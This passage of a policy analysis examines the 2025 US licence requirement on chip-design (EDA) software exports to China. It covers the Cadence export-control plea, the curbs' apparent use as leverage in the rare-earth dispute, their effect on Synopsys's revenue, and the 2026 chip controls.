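BIS had told the suppliers that EDA exports posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. The criminal case against Cadence showed that this risk was real. The company pleaded guilty on 28 July to conspiring to break US export controls, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and agreed to pay the Justice Department and BIS a total of about $140 million.

BIS valued the goods in the 56 illegal exports at $45.3 million. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, using the alias Central South CAD Center. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus, and the two organisations shared staff. After freezing sales to the centre, Cadence agreed to transfer the centre's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with links to the university. The transfer led to two more violations.

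The case is the best security argument for a countrywide requirement. A blacklist works only if the seller recognises the buyer, and this buyer used an alias for years. According to Enterprise Products Partners' *Form 8-K* (2025), BIS also cited China's "military-civil fusion strategy" in its ethane letter. Under that policy, civilian technology and industry serve the armed forces. An official who takes it seriously may regard every civilian customer as a possible route to the military.

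But the Cadence case does not explain why BIS acted in May 2025. The sales to the university had ended in 2020, and by November 2021 BIS knew enough about the alias to send Cadence a letter about it. The sales were also illegal under the earlier rules, and Cadence's employees made them knowingly, so the failure was at least partly one of compliance. And BIS lifted the wider requirement 26 days before it announced the Cadence penalty, without publicly finding that the risk had fallen.

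The bargaining explanation accounts for this timing. A source familiar with discussions inside the US government told Reuters that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions on many more items to make China give way on rare earths. The source was anonymous, but Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, said much the same on the record when he called the curbs "countermeasures" and made their removal conditional on rare-earth deliveries. Bargaining also explains why Washington restricted software, ethane and engines together and released them within two days of each other, though they have little in common as military risks.

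The United States chose to restrict EDA software because China depended on the three suppliers far more than they depended on China. Ethane was a less obvious choice, since about 46 per cent of US ethane exports went to China in 2024 and American producers needed those buyers. Jim Teague, co-chief executive of Enterprise and a Trump supporter, later complained that such measures "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire" (Blum 2025, *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration's ethane export ban to China*).

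BIS cited a military risk because the law allowed it to send this kind of letter only if it found one. Any officials who wanted to use the letters as leverage therefore had to give a security reason.

It is also possible that BIS believed in the risk and Washington traded the restriction away anyway. The shortage of rare earths was hurting American military contractors, so officials could have judged that magnets mattered more to national security than keeping EDA tools from Chinese customers. The withdrawal shows that the restriction was negotiable, and together with Lutnick's condition it makes bargaining the more likely main purpose, but it does not prove that the stated risk was invented. It is unclear whether officials planned the curbs as leverage from the start or began using them that way once the dispute over rare earths grew worse.

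## What the curbs cost and what remained afterwards

The curbs on EDA lasted less than six weeks. A supplier that sells two- or three-year licences can lose a market for that long with little effect on its accounts. Synopsys nonetheless blamed the curbs in part for a poor quarter, and it publishes enough detail to test the claim. Its fiscal year starts in November, so its quarter from May to July 2025 covers the entire period of the curbs.

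### A poor quarter at Synopsys

Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $1.740 billion for that quarter. On 28 May, the day before its letter from BIS arrived, the company had forecast $1.755 billion to about $1.79 billion (Synopsys, 2025). The result looks like a near miss, about $15 million below the bottom of the range.

The comparison understates the shortfall, because Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, on 17 July. Ansys added $78 million in revenue in the last two weeks of the quarter, according to Chang and Chen's *Synopsys' IP business underperforms in 3QFY25, announces 10% workforce reduction*. The May forecast probably left Ansys out, since Synopsys's management said on the September results call that its new forecasts had been "updated to include Ansys". Without Ansys, revenue was about $1.66 billion, roughly $93 million below the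 low end of the May forecast.

The weakness was in design IP, where sales fell 8 per cent from a year earlier to $428 million. Sales in the rest of the business, including EDA tools and Ansys, grew 23 per cent. Chief executive Sassine Ghazi gave three reasons for the poor IP sales:

- The export restrictions had disrupted "design starts", or new chip projects, in China.
- Synopsys had developed IP for a large foundry customer and had not earned the return it expected.
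- Synopsys had assigned engineers to the wrong products, which delayed some IP for data centres.

Ghazi called the first two the primary reasons but did not divide the shortfall between them. Lee Simpson, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimated that IP sales were about $120 million below expectations and said he had not seen the same weakness elsewhere. Cadence, which had been under the same licence requirement six days longer, raised its full-year revenue forecast in late July.

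The curbs would plausibly affect IP first. Synopsys explains in its annual report for fiscal 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that it spreads the revenue from an EDA subscription over the life of the contract, but records the revenue from an IP licence when the customer receives the IP. A Chinese company that postponed a project in June would therefore reduce IP revenue at once, while a decision not to renew its EDA tools might not reduce revenue for a year or more.

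Ghazi also had reason to stress causes outside the company. He admitted that the IP sales plan had been aggressive and that the company had missed warning signs when it made its forecast. Shareholders later sued Synopsys, alleging that it had misled them about the IP business. Synopsys denies the allegation. Ghazi said the restriction had lasted six weeks, but the letter imposing the restriction on Synopsys was in force for 34 days, just under five weeks.

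The curbs may also have threatened the Ansys purchase. By 28 May every regulator except China's had cleared it, according to MarketBeat's *Synopsys Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and Ghazi travelled to China six times during the quarter to work on the deal. Chinese officials therefore had leverage over Synopsys while the curbs were in force. The deal closed 15 days after BIS withdrew the letters, but this timing alone does not prove that the officials tied their approval to the letters.

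### China revenue before and after the letters

Synopsys's revenue in China fell 18 per cent, from $989.5 million in fiscal 2024 to $814.3 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Segment Disclosure*, an online copy of a table in the annual report. Synopsys puts the drop at 22 per cent excluding Ansys, which implies that Ansys's revenue in China was about $40 million between July and October.

The table below gives China revenue in millions of dollars, including Ansys from 17 July 2025.

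| Period | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to April | 463 | 331 | −28% | 451 |
| May to July | 267 | 247 | −7% | 255 |
| August to October | 260 | 236 | −9% | – |
| Full year | 990 | 814 | −18% | – |

Most of the decline came before BIS sent any letter. Revenue in the six months to April 2025 was 28 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* gives a fall of 29 per cent for the last quarter before the letters. A change in Synopsys's fiscal calendar made that half-year ten days shorter than the one before, but this explains only a small part of the drop. The half-year accounts for about $131 million, or three-quarters, of the full year's $175 million decline. Leaving Ansys out of the later months lowers that share to about 60 per cent.

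China revenue rose in the quarter of the curbs to about 50 per cent above the average of the previous two quarters. Hardware deliveries, or orders that customers placed in July after the restrictions ended, could explain the rise. The regional totals do not separate products, so they do not show the cause.

The letters were therefore not the main cause of the year's decline in China, but they may still have cost Synopsys a good deal. Revenue might have recovered faster without them, and contracts that customers did not sign in June 2025 would reduce revenue mostly in later years. The annual report also blames "China export control restrictions", which covers both the May letters and older measures, such as the blacklisting of particular Chinese companies.

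Analysts' forecasts do not provide a clean comparison either. Visible Alpha's consensus forecast for China revenue in fiscal 2025 was $830 million, and actual revenue excluding Ansys was about $770 million. But Visible Alpha published that consensus after news of the curbs, so it does not show what analysts would have expected without them.

### The recovery in 2026

In the nine months to July 2026, Synopsys's revenue in China was $707 million, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. Ansys probably accounts for nearly all of the increase, because Synopsys's figures included its sales for all nine months in 2026 but for only two weeks of the same period in 2025. China provided about 5 or 6 per cent of Ansys's revenue in fiscal 2025. If that share stayed the same, Synopsys's other revenue in China was roughly the same as a year earlier and about a fifth lower than in the same months of 2024.

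Synopsys's design IP business took about a year to recover. Synopsys (2026) reported that it had returned to yearly growth in the quarter to July 2026. Revenue was $474 million, 11 per cent higher than in the weak quarter of 2025 but only 2 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2024. Ghazi had predicted a muted year for IP, partly because he expected the trouble in China to continue. The recovery does not show how much the curbs had contributed to the earlier weakness, because the problems with the foundry customer and with Synopsys's own planning could have eased over the same period.

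### Chinese chip designers and domestic EDA firms

Ghazi said that Chinese chip designers were asking whether to commit to Synopsys for several years, and how broad that commitment should be. They also asked whether, once they had started a chip, they would be able to finish it and "tape it out", meaning send the completed design to the foundry. He said this caution outlasted the restriction.

The customers had reason to worry. A company that has built a supplier's IP into a chip cannot replace it without redoing part of the design, and a team that changes EDA tools halfway through a project has to recheck much of its work. BIS had shown in May 2025 that it could stop support and updates without notice. Ghazi's account is good evidence that designers hesitated, but weak evidence of how much chip development China lost, because he was explaining Synopsys's results and did not say how many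 projects customers had delayed or cancelled.

That hesitation gave Chinese EDA firms an opportunity. BIS had already put the largest of them, Empyrean, on the Entity List in December 2024, and China had been trying to replace foreign chip-design tools since long before the letters. Synopsys's falling sales in the six months before May 2025 could reflect a shift to domestic suppliers, weak demand or earlier export controls. In its annual report, Synopsys attributes the difficult conditions in China to the economy and trade restrictions.

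It is also hard to tell whether the letters reduced the foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market. The 2025 estimates of more than 70 per cent and of 80 to 90 per cent are not successive measurements by one method, so the gap between them does not show a decline. Any shift the letters caused would appear slowly, because customers who signed two- or three-year contracts shortly before May 2025 will not have to choose again until 2027 or 2028.

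### The October 2025 threat to control "critical software"

Software became an issue in the trade dispute again in October 2025. On 9 October the ministry announced a large expansion of China's rare-earth controls. The next day President Trump wrote on Truth Social that from 1 November the United States would add a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and impose export controls on "any and all critical software". He did not define the term. EDA was an obvious candidate, but the phrase could have covered many other kinds of program.

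The ministry replied on 12 October. It accused Washington of a double standard, pointing out that the US control list had more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900, and said that threatening high tariffs was not the right way to deal with China. It also complained that the United States had introduced a series of restrictions since the two sides met in Madrid in September. On 2 June, it had made a similar argument about the EDA letters.

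Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on another truce. China suspended its 9 October controls for a year but kept the rare-earth licensing it had introduced in April. The United States did not go ahead with the extra tariff or the software controls. It also suspended for a year a rule announced in late September that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule would have stopped EDA suppliers from selling freely to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese groups.

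This time, unlike in May, Washington had used software as leverage without restricting any sales.

### Chip controls in 2026

The US both tightened and eased its chip controls in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of certain chips for China, replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review.

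By June the two governments were again arguing over guidance. In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Liu (2026) reports that Beijing criticised a new US document on AI chips that lawyers considered mostly a clarification. Existing rules already restricted purchases of advanced AI chips by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

The June 2026 dispute resembled the one over Huawei's chips in May 2025, when the ministry said that BIS guidance had "seriously violated" the Geneva consensus. Both times, Beijing objected to a document that, in the American view, explained existing law. The objection has some force, because guidance can stop sales that companies had believed legal. But neither document concerned EDA, so the 2026 complaint is not evidence that the curbs on design software had returned.

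The Bureau of Industry and Security made a larger change on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

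The rule also affects chip designers through foundries, which must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong to a restricted category. BIS has now reduced the ways of overcoming that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. A Chinese company may therefore be able to license American EDA tools and still struggle to have an advanced chip made abroad.

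### Whether the EDA licence requirement has returned

BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention a licence requirement for EDA software. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement for the five additional countries also covers software and technology related to advanced computing items. This requirement is much narrower than the May 2025 letters, and China is not one of the five countries. The rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, so the summary alone does not rule out a smaller change to 3D991 or 3E991.

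Hart (2026), in *US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software*, wrote in September that Washington had extended its export controls to EDA tools for advanced chips. The article's key points do not identify a BIS rule or a company disclosure. They cite an executive order on American investment in Chinese technology and federal grants to chipmakers, neither of which is an export control on software. Without support from BIS, a supplier or a major news organisation, the report is not good evidence of a new restriction.

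As of early December 2026, no known BIS rule had restored the countrywide licence requirement of May 2025, and no known company disclosure had reported its return. The narrower controls from 2022 and 2024 remained. BIS could still impose a new requirement by private letter, in which case the first public sign would probably be a supplier's announcement, as it was in 2025.

Synopsys warns investors in its annual report that requirements "of this or similar nature" could return, and says it cannot predict when. In its forecast of 28 May 2025, the company assumed no further changes to export controls, and the BIS letter arrived the next day. It made the same assumption in its forecasts of December 2025 and August 2026.
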